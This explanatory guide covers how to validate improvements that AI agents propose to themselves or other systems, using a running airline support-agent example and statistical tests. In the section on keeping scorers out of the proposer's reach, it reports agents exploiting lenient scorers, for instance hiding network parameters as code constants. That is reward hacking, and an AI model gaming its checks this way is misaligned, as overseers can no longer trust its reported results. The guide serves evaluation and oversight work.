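# How to validate AI-proposed improvements before relying on them: repetition, negative cases, rollback and human review

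## How AI systems propose and keep improvements, and when a finding is established

An AI-proposed improvement is a change to an AI system that a language model, or an agent built on one, has written and usually also tested. The change can be a sentence in a prompt, a few lines of code, a new training method or a new set of model weights. Google, Microsoft and other companies have for years used an older form of automated tuning called AutoML, which tries variations of a model's settings, often at random, and keeps those that score well. Kahn (2026) explains in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the newer systems differ because an agent reads research papers and forms hypotheses about what to try next. Validation means checking, before anyone relies on such a change, whether it does what its test score suggests.

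Researchers call these systems self-improving or self-evolving, and recursively self-improving when the improved system also makes the next change. In all of them, the change persists after the current task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts revising the agent that will solve later tasks as self-evolution, but not revising the solution to a single task. The distinction matters for validation because a mistake in a retained change can affect every task that follows, not just one answer.

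### The improvement loop

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of such systems, split each round of improvement into three operations. With A for the whole system (the model plus the prompts, memory, skills, tools and code around it) and t for the round, they write, in slightly simplified notation:

A(t+1) = R( A(t), F( P( A(t) ) ) )

P generates a candidate, the proposed new version. F inspects or tests the candidate and attaches feedback. R compares the candidate with the incumbent, the version now in use, and selects which one enters the next round.

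Suppose an airline runs a support agent that can look up, change and cancel bookings. A second model, the proposer, reads transcripts of failed conversations and finds that the agent sometimes cancelled a flight when the customer had only asked what cancelling would cost. It writes a candidate prompt, which adds the instruction "confirm before any cancellation" to the old one. A program, the verifier, scores both prompts on the same 200 held-out tasks, which were not used to propose or choose the candidate, by comparing the final state of each booking with the correct one. An acceptance rule then determines from the scores whether the candidate replaces the old prompt. If the new prompt goes live, the proposer's next batch of transcripts will come from conversations shaped by it.

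| Invented results on 200 tasks | New prompt solves | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt solves | 102 | 8 | 110 |
| Old prompt fails | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The success rate rises from 55% to 61%, a net gain of 12 tasks. The two versions get different results on 28 tasks, called discordant tasks. Only the new prompt solves 20 of these, and only the old prompt solves the other 8. The remaining 172 tasks don't help show which prompt is better, because both versions solve them or both fail. Real test sets are often smaller. For example, the airline part of τ²-bench, a public test of agents that hold a dialogue and use tools, had 50 tasks when Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran their agents on it in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*.

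Prompts are the easiest thing to change, and GEPA does roughly what the airline's proposer does: it reads records of past runs, drafts revised instructions and scores them before keeping any. Other proposers revise skills (stored procedures for a type of task), memory entries, tools or the agent's own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the program of a coding agent and keeps an archive of tested versions that later ones branch from. The model's weights are the hardest to change. SEAL, another system that Zhou and colleagues describe, has a model write its own training material, fine-tunes the model on it, and uses the updated model's performance as the reward for writing better material.

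A proposer can also work on the training recipe. The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that the researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits one file containing a language model and its training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks whether it predicts unseen text better than before, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again, completing about twelve experiments an hour. Kahn reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. The agent was tuning a much smaller model than itself, so this was not recursive self-improvement, though the loop has the same structure.

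### Keep-if-better, the usual acceptance rule

Karpathy's agent decides by a rule that fits on one line. Accept the candidate c′ in place of the incumbent c if and only if

ŝ(c′) > ŝ(c),

where ŝ is the measured score, for example the share of tasks solved. This is keep-if-better, also known as greedy acceptance. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, calls it "near-universal" among self-evolving agents. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, make the milder statement that most acceptance rules in use keep a revision when it raises an average validation score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, find the same step in prompt optimisers, in agents that revise their own memories and tools, and in searches over computer programs.

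"Near-universal" is probably a slight overstatement, mainly because a number of systems check less than this. In the classification by Zhou and colleagues, ACE and A-MEM, two well-known methods that accumulate notes and strategies, keep new material without a separate performance test. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey of robotics by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), treats the requirement that a change not lower success on later tasks as the stricter standard, and notes that many systems use a weaker check, such as whether the code compiles. A few systems require more. Designer-RSI replays old cases with the revised skill and accepts the revision only if at least one case improves and none gets worse.

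Keep-if-better can also discard useful changes, because a single score measures only a change's immediate effect and some changes help later. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent whose web searches keep failing for an unknown reason. Its first edit only adds the request parameters to the log. The score doesn't change, so a strict keep-if-better rule rejects the edit, even though the agent would have seen in the new log that a badly formatted date was causing the failures.

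### Keeping a change and knowing that it works

A measured score is the true success rate plus an error, which depends on the tasks that happen to be in the test set and on the random draws during the run. Writing s for the true rate and e for the error, the measured gain is

ŝ(c′) − ŝ(c) = [s(c′) − s(c)] + [e(c′) − e(c)].

Keep-if-better decides by the left-hand side, but the airline wants to know the first bracket on the right. Where the second bracket dominates, the loop keeps a change that brings no real improvement, which is a false acceptance. This can happen often. Shawn counted 13 to 21 false acceptances per run in one set of runs where no real gain was available.

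The last "Kept Improvement" in the progress chart of Karpathy's project was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137, as a reader pointed out on Hacker News and the chart's own label confirms. The seed fixes the random draws in a training run, including the model's starting weights. Changing it doesn't improve the method, so the better result was luck. Most lucky changes are harder to spot because they come with a plausible explanation. Prime Intellect, which benchmarks AI agents on a similar task of speeding up model training, warns that improvements there are hard to distinguish from differences between seeds.

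A real gain can also be limited to one setting. Every experiment in *autoresearch* runs for five minutes on whatever machine is present, so the loop searches for the best model that machine can train in that time. Karpathy says that results from different hardware are not comparable. A faster graphics card completes more training steps in five minutes, so a different model could well perform best on it.

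A change can improve the score used to judge it and still damage something else. Hamm and Zhang ran a loop that edited one prompt shared by six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average success rate from 0.39 to 0.61, while success on simple geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. They noticed the drop because they scored geometry separately, and they add that none of their rules protects behaviour that no category measures. Such trade-offs do not appear to be rare. Tayebati and colleagues replayed earlier sessions to test rules that their agents had written for themselves, and rejected 383. Of these, 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but made worse something that had worked before. Checking only the original failure would have let all 211 through. The figure covers only rejected rules, so it does not show how often proposals in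 general do harm.

These errors carry over into later work. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied SkillOpt, a system that edits an agent's skill document with a keep-if-better rule. An edit that raises the average but breaks something becomes part of the document, and later edits build on it. A lucky score can also keep out a better prompt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the airline's old and new prompts both have a true rate of 55%, but the new one scored 61% by chance. If the airline keeps choosing between prompts on the same 200 tasks, a third prompt with a true rate of 58% has to beat 61%, and may well lose to the worse prompt. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The pattern of gains in their experiments is consistent with it, though they did not isolate the cause.

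### Repetition and reproduction

Two kinds of further experiment address these doubts. Repetition means running the same experiment again in the same setting with new random draws. It helps show whether the result was due to luck, but even a hundred repetitions on one graphics card don't show what would happen on another. Reproduction means obtaining the result in a different setting, such as another model, scale, dataset or implementation, and it helps show how widely the result holds.

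Scientific bodies have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in conflicting ways. The US National Academies define reproducibility as getting the same result from the same data and code, and replicability as getting a consistent result from new data. The Association for Computing Machinery used the two words in roughly the opposite senses until it swapped them in 2020. It is therefore safer to look at what the researchers in a given paper reran than at what they call it.

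Karpathy applied the 20 *autoresearch* changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster. This reproduction at another scale is fairly encouraging, but it tested the changes together, so it does not show which of them produced the gain or whether a few contributed nothing. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next.

Such a failure need not mean that the first score was luck. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a result that could not be reproduced because a software dependency had changed, although the discrepancy at first looked like seed noise. The resulting advice is to check the software before blaming the seed, and to record the model revision, library versions and exact evaluation script so that later discrepancies can be traced.

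Findings about improvement loops need to pass the same tests. Shawn reported that when no real gains were available, keep-if-better lowered the most fragile agent's accuracy by 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but not in the preregistered runs that followed. Their models and tasks overlapped only partly with Shawn's, so his result may still hold for the agents that showed it, but it is not safe to assume that keep-if-better generally makes systems worse over time.

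### The states of a finding

The change, a sentence in the airline's prompt, is separate from the finding, which is the claim that this sentence raises the share of solved tasks by roughly a certain amount under a particular regime, meaning the model, scale, data and tools used in the test. The airline can keep the sentence in its prompt for months while the finding remains uncertain.

A finding is proposed when only the proposer's reasoning supports it. After a favourable test, it is provisionally kept. The system may then use the change, but nobody should yet cite the finding as a reason for other decisions or copy the change into other systems. Nearly everything accepted under a keep-if-better rule has this provisional status. A finding becomes established within a regime once it has passed the checks that its intended use requires. It is withdrawn if evidence emerges against it or if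 the evidence for it turns out to have been unsound. The project behind *What Broke & Why* retracted a claim because it rested on a single seed and a noisy measure.

Tayebati and colleagues built a working system that does something close to this. Each rule the agent writes for itself starts as a candidate, can become active, and may later be retired. A candidate may influence the agent while the system measures its effect. It becomes active only if it improves results on the failure that prompted it without making protected cases worse by more than a fixed margin, and the system records which case and metric justified the promotion. The system also tests active rules as a group, because rules that are harmless individually can interfere with each other. However, each promotion rests on at most five replayed sessions or, where replay is impossible, three new sessions with no check for side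 effects. This is thin evidence, so many active rules would still count as provisionally kept by the standard used here.

A finding can also stop counting as established even if no one refutes it. If the airline replaces the model behind its agent, what it established about the old model remains true of that model but is only a promising proposal for the new one.

After its single test, the airline's instruction is provisionally kept. Whether it can go further depends on the answers to these questions:

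1. Is the gain real? Twenty tasks against eight could be chance, all the more so if the proposer tried forty other sentences first and reported the best.
2. Does it hold elsewhere, for instance with a different model behind the agent, or on the airline's Spanish-language line?
3. Where does it fail, and where should it make no difference? A question about baggage should get the same answer as before. A customer who has already confirmed twice may lose patience.
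4. What did it break? The eight newly failed tasks may have nothing in common, or they may all be group bookings. The program that marks the tasks looks only at the final booking, so it would miss conversations that had become twice as long.
5. Can the airline undo it? Deleting the sentence takes a moment, but notes that the agent saved while following it, and later edits that assume it, stay behind.
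6. Who has to agree? The engineers can judge the test results, while the people who answer for refunds may know of cancellations that must go through at once.

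## Fixing the claim and testing the scorer before the experiment

The airline's first test gave 122 solved tasks against 110, but nobody had written down beforehand what the new sentence was supposed to achieve. If the total had stayed flat, someone could still have claimed success by pointing to fewer wrongful cancellations or a gain on group bookings. Before the next experiment, the airline can, with little effort, decide exactly what it claims and check whether its scorer can distinguish a good conversation from a bad one.

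### Writing down the claim

Experiments on language models give researchers a lot of room to choose the result afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrated this with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher who reported only some of the combinations could have claimed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. An agent that tries variations overnight could select its results in the same way.

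Preregistration removes much of it. The researcher commits to the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting data, as clinical trials have long had to. Vaccaro's template for AI experiments asks for the exact model version and full prompt, the primary outcome, the decision rule, the version of any model used as a judge, the treatment of malformed answers, and the number of prompts and models tried beforehand. For the airline, a dated file that the proposer cannot change would do. The vague claim "asking for confirmation makes the agent more reliable" could then become this:

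| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Add "confirm before any cancellation" as the last line of the prompt, and change nothing else |
| Regime | Current model version, tools and booking rules; conversations in English |
| Expected effect | The share of tasks solved rises by 5 percentage points, mainly on tasks that involve cancelling |
| Smallest useful effect | 3 points, because every extra question lengthens the conversation |
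| Measure | The final booking equals the correct one, according to a fixed version of the scorer |
| Earlier attempts | All other sentences the proposer tried, with their scores |
| Stopping rule | Both prompts attempt a preset number of new tasks, and nobody reads the totals before the end |
| Against the claim | A gain clearly below 3 points, or newly solved tasks that mostly have nothing to do with cancelling |

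If the uncertainty around the measured gain covers both 0 and 5 points, the experiment has settled nothing and the old prompt stays.

Without a smallest useful effect, a loop can accept noise indefinitely. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an agent answering questions about long chat histories. By default, the loop accepted any change that did not lower accuracy on 100 held-out questions. In one of five random splits of the questions, it accepted six changes, and the agent's accuracy ended one point higher because it gained seven correct answers and lost six. Five of the six changes were prompt edits, and three of those edits had raised accuracy by one point or not at all when the loop accepted them.

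A stopping rule prevents a related error, which is checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they are favourable. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, simulated comparisons between driving programs with no real gain. An ordinary statistical test meant to wrongly accept 2.5% of such comparisons accepted 5.9% when the researchers checked it after every ten drives. They also built a test that can be checked after every pair of runs, because its interval widens to account for the repeated checks, and it accepted none. The airline can use either a preset number of tasks or a test of this kind, but it has to choose before starting the experiment.

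The last row of the table is for a prediction of where the gain will appear. If the newly solved tasks are about baggage rather than unwanted cancellations, the score may have risen for some other reason, or by luck. Ganesan (2026) built this check into *Infinity Machine*, a research agent that is allowed to rewrite its own prompts and tools. For each proposed edit, the agent must state the evidence, the root cause and the failures the edit should fix. A separate program then compares the prediction with the results for each task, and an agent whose predictions keep failing gets fewer turns. The idea is sensible but untried, since no edit with such a prediction had reached the acceptance stage in the runs Ganesan reports.

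The 122 against 110 result counts as a pilot and cannot confirm the new claim, because the airline wrote the claim after seeing it. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) studied small models repairing their own failed programs. An effect noticed in one stage of the study was only a hypothesis for the next, where it got one retest with new random seeds and new outputs. In one such comparison of 290 cases, showing a model the facts from its failed test run rescued a net 15 more cases than showing it generic text of the same shape. However, the difference reversed direction in a small sample of other tasks. New runs on familiar tasks could not have revealed that, so the airline needs new tasks as well as new runs.

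The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to keep trying until something works, and harder for readers to notice that this happened. This reply seems right for improvement loops, provided that only the confirming experiment must be preregistered. The proposer can still explore freely, so long as nobody presents the exploration as a test.

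### Three sets of tasks

The proposer has to see some failures to suggest repairs, and a repair written for particular failures often does well on them. Nakajima's loop therefore used 50 questions to draft changes and 100 others to decide whether to keep them. In an early run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the 50 questions and by 4 points on the other 100.

The 100 questions are still not a clean final test, because the loop consults them again for each candidate that gets that far. Nakajima recommends a third set that the loop uses neither for drafting nor for acceptance. For the airline, this means three groups of tasks:

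- **Proposal tasks**, whose transcripts and scores the proposer may read in full.
- **The selection set**, whose scores decide which candidate stays. The proposer should learn only whether the airline accepted its candidate.
- **The final held-out set**, which the airline opens once, after it has made its choice.

The original 200 tasks were held out when the airline first used them. Their results now give the airline a reason to keep the sentence, so the tasks belong to the selection set from here on, and further choices based on them will tend to overstate the gain. The airline should also assign all conversations from the same incident to one group. Otherwise, conversations with two customers from the same disrupted flight may end up in different groups, and the "new" task will be nearly a copy of an old one.

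Even a perfect scorer cannot replace separate tasks. Huang and colleagues split the difference between the gain a loop reports and the gain under conditions it has never seen into two parts:

reported gain − gain on unseen conditions = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error is the reported gain minus the true gain on the loop's own data. The transfer gap is that true gain minus the gain on unseen conditions. In one set of runs, retrained driving programs gained about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the data the loop used for evaluation, but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in a city they had not trained on. When the researchers replaced the loop's learned judge with the exact score, their test still accepted 8 of 15 such candidates on the loop's own data. Most of the loss already appeared on new drives in familiar cities, so the unfamiliar city was not the main problem.

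### Keeping the scorer out of the proposer's reach

A proposer can write unreliable tests even though it knows what it changed. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs. After ten rounds, the programs for all 35 combinations of model and game scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in hidden games. A model can produce misleading scores like these without cheating if its tests cover only easy situations or rely on the same mistaken assumption as the program.

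Guo and colleagues then added a fixed, hidden comparison with the incumbent, from which the agent learned only whether its candidate had been accepted. On the game Breakout, this improved the final result for all six models they compared. Showing the agent the scores from the comparison made the result worse for five models and left one unchanged, though the averages are rough because there were only three runs per model.

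The paper's evidence that the hidden comparison must be independent is weaker than it looks. In a smaller experiment with the same number of proposals in each condition, the average final score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden comparison. A gate that used the agent's own tests, but kept the old version whenever a candidate failed them, reached 13.9, so most of the benefit came from not overwriting good versions. The better argument for independence is how uninformative the self-written scores were.

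Denying write access is necessary but doesn't make a bad scorer safe. Ganesan kept the scorers and private tasks outside the agents' working environment, and the agents still exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within one round. One task rewarded the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent moved four of the network's five parameters into the code as constants, which the scorer did not count, so the network was scored as having one parameter. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their own notes before Ganesan noticed it in the scores, so reading those notes is an easy safeguard.

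### Testing a scorer that is a program

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that an improvement loop can be no better than its evaluator. The airline's program, which checks only the final booking, seems objective, but such a check can pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In many tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged booking, which is also the result when the agent does nothing.

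This matters a great deal for the airline's sentence, because an instruction to confirm first makes the agent act less often. If the agent asks, waits and never cancels, it passes every task whose correct outcome is an unchanged booking. Some of the 20 newly solved tasks could be such tasks. The airline should run a do-nothing agent through the tasks, note which ones that agent passes, and report the results on those separately.

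A few artificial cases with known answers can reveal other faults in the scorer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes such a probe of τ-bench, which needed no model calls. A recorded conversation that had passed scored 1.0. A copy with one wrong database entry and another with a wrong answer to the customer both scored 0. The probe also showed that 5 of 115 retail tasks accept an empty run.

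The test cases should include a good result and a better one, to check that the better one scores higher. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent set itself the task of finding a sorting network with as few comparison steps as possible, but entered the scoring range backwards. A network with 186 steps scored 1.0, the known record of 180 scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. An automatic validation, an audit by another agent and an independent check of the final answer all missed the mistake, because none of them tested whether a better network scored higher.

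Failures need inspection too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses language models to read failed τ-bench conversations alongside the airline's policy and the answer key. The models classify a failure as the benchmark's fault only if the agent followed the policy and reasonably did what the customer wanted, and an error in the task best explains the result. The 70 tasks that fail under both of the airline's prompts would be good ones to inspect first.

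The score also depends on what the program measures. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour give different results on some tasks, including a reservation cancellation. An agent that cancels without asking for confirmation still leaves the booking in the correct state if the customer did want to cancel. An airline that cares whether the agent asked first has to check the conversation as well.

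### Verifier strength

Checking conversations usually means using a language model as a judge, and a judge makes mistakes of its own. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measure how far a verifier agrees with a trusted reference on the same recorded runs. Their measure, verifier strength, is the Matthews correlation:

σ = (a·d − b·c) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a is the number of runs that both the verifier and the reference pass, and d is the number that both fail. The verifier wrongly passes b runs (false admits) and wrongly fails c runs (false rejects). Perfect agreement gives 1, a verdict unrelated to the reference gives 0, and complete disagreement gives −1.

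Plain accuracy can mislead when most runs are good. Suppose that 90 of 100 conversations are good and 10 are bad:

| Invented verdicts | Good, passed (a) | Bad, passed (b) | Good, failed (c) | Bad, failed (d) | Accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Imperfect judge | 80 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 88% | 0.54 |

The verifier that approves everything is right more often than the imperfect judge, although its verdict contains no information. For the judge, the numerator of σ is 80 × 8 − 2 × 10 = 620 and the denominator is about 1,153, so σ is about 0.54. For the verifier that approves everything, both are zero, and σ is 0 by convention.

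Wang and Qi compared several verifiers on 20 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four runs of each task. Their reference was a program that checks the final database and, where a task requires it, what the agent told the customer. It passed 38 runs and failed 42.

| Verifier | Runs scored | σ | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 80 | 0.70 | 10% | 21% |
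| Comparison with the expected actions | 72 | 0.67 | 21% | 12% |
| Approves everything | 80 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The judge made 4 false admits and 8 false rejects, so σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) ≈ 0.70, with a wide interval of 0.36 to 1.00. All four false admits came from one task and the eight false rejects from two others, so the 12 errors are effectively three, each repeated over several runs. Running the same 20 tasks more often would barely narrow the interval.

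The two middling verifiers have nearly the same strength but seem to err in opposite directions, although 20 tasks are too few to be sure. A false admit is probably worse for the airline because it can let a harmful prompt through, so the airline should set a separate limit on false admits. To be reasonably confident that the false-admit rate is below 5%, it would need to test a verifier on roughly 59 different failed tasks and find no false admits. A verifier that wrongly passes 5% of failed tasks would have only about a 5% chance of making no errors on 59 such tasks (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

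It is reasonable to expect weak verifiers to pick worse changes, but no particular threshold for verifier strength has good support yet. Wang and Qi corrupted the reference's verdicts at random and let the weakened verifier choose among eight candidate prompts. When its strength was near zero, the prompt it chose solved 6.7 percentage points fewer held-out tasks than the one the intact reference chose. But the trend could easily be chance, and it did not appear in the retail tasks. Wang and Qi estimate that confirming it would take about 220 held-out tasks.

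A verifier's measured strength also depends on the reference it is scored against. If the reference program passes an agent that did nothing, a judge that correctly fails that agent loses points. Where the program is doubtful, people should label a balanced set of conversations once, so the airline can score every new verifier against those labels.

### Judges that do not respond to the evidence

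Wang and Qi found a more basic failure in their own platform, which improves customers' agents. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform uses a language model judge to score the diversity of the training data from 0 to 1. Data drawn from many starting tasks should score higher than data in which a few tasks supply most of the examples. Wang and Qi tested the judge ten times at each of four levels of imbalance. It returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, and again when they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt. The platform had treated the judge as working because it always returned a score.

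The same failure, an identical score at all four levels, occurred in 9 of the 37 configurations. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone is weak evidence against that model. Stronger evidence is that both larger models responded to imbalance on identical data. With six starting tasks instead of three, however, the small model's score also fell as the imbalance grew, from 0.94 to 0.37. A scorer that passes this check in one configuration may therefore fail it in another.

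One can test a judge by removing every trace of the property it is meant to measure from a real input, running both versions equally often, and checking whether the score changes. Setting the property to a neutral value is not enough, because the judge would still see a value. Wang and Qi's test took 40 calls. An airline that uses a judge to check whether its agent obtained confirmation could cut the confirming exchange from some conversations. If the scores stay the same, the judge is responding to something else, such as a polite tone.

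A judge that passes this test may still respond too weakly, and reversing the answer or the criterion can reveal this. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced medical answers written to meet a criterion with answers written to violate it. The judge correctly changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion instead, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, and another small model wrote the reversed texts, so some pairs may have been faulty. Current large judges may do much better, but they can be tested the same way.

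Wang and Qi repaired their judge by replacing the vague criterion with a numerical rule that anyone can check. If a single starting task supplies more than half of the examples, the score may not go above 0.10. On matched data above that share, the judge scored 0.10 or lower in all 30 runs, whereas under the original wording it had never scored that low in 30 runs. A few lines of code would apply a rule this precise more reliably than a language model. The airline could likewise replace "did the agent confirm appropriately?" with "fail any conversation in which the agent cancels before the customer has said yes". The tool log shows when the cancellation happened, so the judge only has to find the customer's yes.

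Settings can also fail without reporting an error. Wang and Qi's company gateway dropped the required output format from their requests this way. They recommend testing a setting with an input whose answer would differ if the setting had no effect.

Finally, a new candidate can produce mistakes unlike any the scorer has been tested on. In a robot simulation, Huang and colleagues studied a classifier that judged whether a robot had put an object in a basket. After one round of retraining, the robot often held the object at the basket's edge, which looked like success, and the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. Three of five ready-made judges accepted more. The largest accepted only 3% of failures but also rejected about three in ten real successes. The airline should include conversations produced by the new prompt in its judge's test set. It should repeat the test whenever the judge's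 model, prompt or settings change, since Wang and Qi treat any strength measured before such a change as unmeasured.

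## Repeating the experiment: how many runs and how many tasks

Even with a perfect scorer, the airline's new prompt would not solve exactly 122 of 200 tasks on every run. The airline has to measure how much its results vary by chance before it can tell whether a gain of 12 tasks is a real improvement.

### Where the variation comes from

A prompt's score varies for two main reasons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation from the choice of tasks data noise, and variation from the model answering the same task differently prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of an average score, in slightly simplified notation, as

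Var = (V + S/K) / n

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task. V measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and S is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the S term, while adding tasks shrinks both the V and S terms.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Two runs per task then cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition can even be useless. Wang imagines two models that never change their answers to a set of 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Running them again reproduces the lead exactly, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse it.

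Changes to a training recipe or to model weights add a third source of variation, because training involves chance. An unlucky training run can lower success on many tasks at once, so averaging out the bad luck requires repeating the training rather than testing the resulting model on more tasks.

| Source of chance | More runs on the same tasks | More tasks | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
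| Which tasks are in the test | No effect | Reduce it | No effect |
| The model's random sampling | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Training seed and training data | No effect | No effect | Reduce it |

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much results differ between runs when nothing has changed. The airline can measure it by running the old prompt several times on the same tasks.

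In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve coding-agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, for 60,000 attempts in all. For each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A gain of 2 or 3 points between two single runs could therefore be due to chance alone. The agents used open models, and others may vary more or less, so the airline needs to measure the variation in its own system.

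Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not remove the variation. Even at temperature 0, small numerical differences in the serving software can change a word, and the agent's later steps build on that word. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens (word fragments) were identical. The agent then searched a single file in one run and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory and succeeded. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation because doing so changes the agent under test and can turn prediction noise, which repetition reduces, into data noise, which it doesn't.

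Total scores can make an agent look steadier than it is. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, ran an unchanged agent three times on 51 tasks with a simulated robot arm. It solved 30, 30 and 31. But the outcome changed at least once on 20 of the tasks, and a task had about a 26% chance of coming out differently in two identical runs. If tasks vary independently, that flip rate implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 tasks per run, several times that of the three totals. The totals were close partly by luck. Estimating the noise floor from the results on each task, as Wang recommends, is much better than estimating it from a handful of totals.

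Suppose the airline runs the old prompt twice on its 200 tasks and 24 of them change outcome, an invented figure. Run-to-run variation would then account for most of the 28 tasks whose outcomes differ between the old and new prompts. The airline could not attribute any one of the eight new failures to the new sentence without running that task again.

The same two runs can test the comparison procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If a procedure often finds a significant difference between such samples, it understates its error. This problem seems to be common, since the same paper cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

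### Paired comparison and the sign test

Both prompts attempted the same tasks, so a hard task was hard for both. Comparing the prompts task by task removes much of this shared variation without extra runs. If the airline instead treated 55% and 61% as results from two unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points, and chance alone would produce a gain of 6 points or more about 11% of the time.

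With one run per task, the comparison rests on the 28 discordant tasks. If the new sentence makes no difference, each of them is equally likely to favour either prompt, like a coin toss. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use the exact one-sided sign test, which gives the chance of at least as many wins as the candidate had:

p = P( Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊ )

M is the number of discordant tasks, n₊ is the number that only the candidate solves, and Bin(M, ½) is the number of heads in M fair coin tosses. For 20 wins among 28 discordant tasks, p is about 0.018. If the same net gain of 12 came from 60 wins and 48 losses, p would be about 0.14, because a difference of 12 arises fairly often by chance among 108 discordant tasks.

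The 0.018 is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the sentence is no better, not the probability that the sentence is useless. It needs a correction if the proposer tried other sentences first.

A small p-value also doesn't show that the gain is large enough to matter. The 95% interval for the airline's gain runs from about 1 to 11 points. It excludes zero but includes gains below 3 points, which the airline had decided were too small to justify the extra question.

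The coin-toss reasoning also requires independent tasks. When Miller allowed for related questions in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. Ten conversations about the same cancelled flight may provide little more evidence than one. Repeated runs also don't count as extra tasks. If the airline runs each of 200 tasks five times, it should average the five results for each task and then compare the 200 averages. Treating all 1,000 results as separate coin tosses would overstate the evidence.

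### How many tasks

On each task, the difference between the prompts is +1, 0 or −1. Its variance is roughly d, the share of discordant tasks, so the standard error of the measured gain over n tasks is about √(d/n). To detect a true gain reliably, the test needs a gain of several standard errors. This gives

n = (z_a + z_b)² d / gain²

where z_a depends on the accepted error rate and z_b on the power, which is the chance of detecting a gain that really exists. For a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power, z_a is 1.645 and z_b is 0.842, and the squared sum is about 6.18. The airline's d is 28/200 = 0.14.

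| True gain | Tasks needed if d = 0.14 | Tasks needed if d = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | about 240 | about 480 |
| 5 points | about 350 | about 690 |
| 3 points | about 960 | about 1,920 |
| 2 points | about 2,160 | about 4,330 |

Halving the gain you want to detect quadruples the number of tasks you need, so small public tests can't reliably detect small improvements. With the same d, a single run on 50 tasks, the size of the airline set in τ²-bench, would reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more. Yang and Xu calculated that their 33 held-out robot tasks, run once, could reliably detect only gains of about 25 points or more. Under somewhat different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gain requires 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

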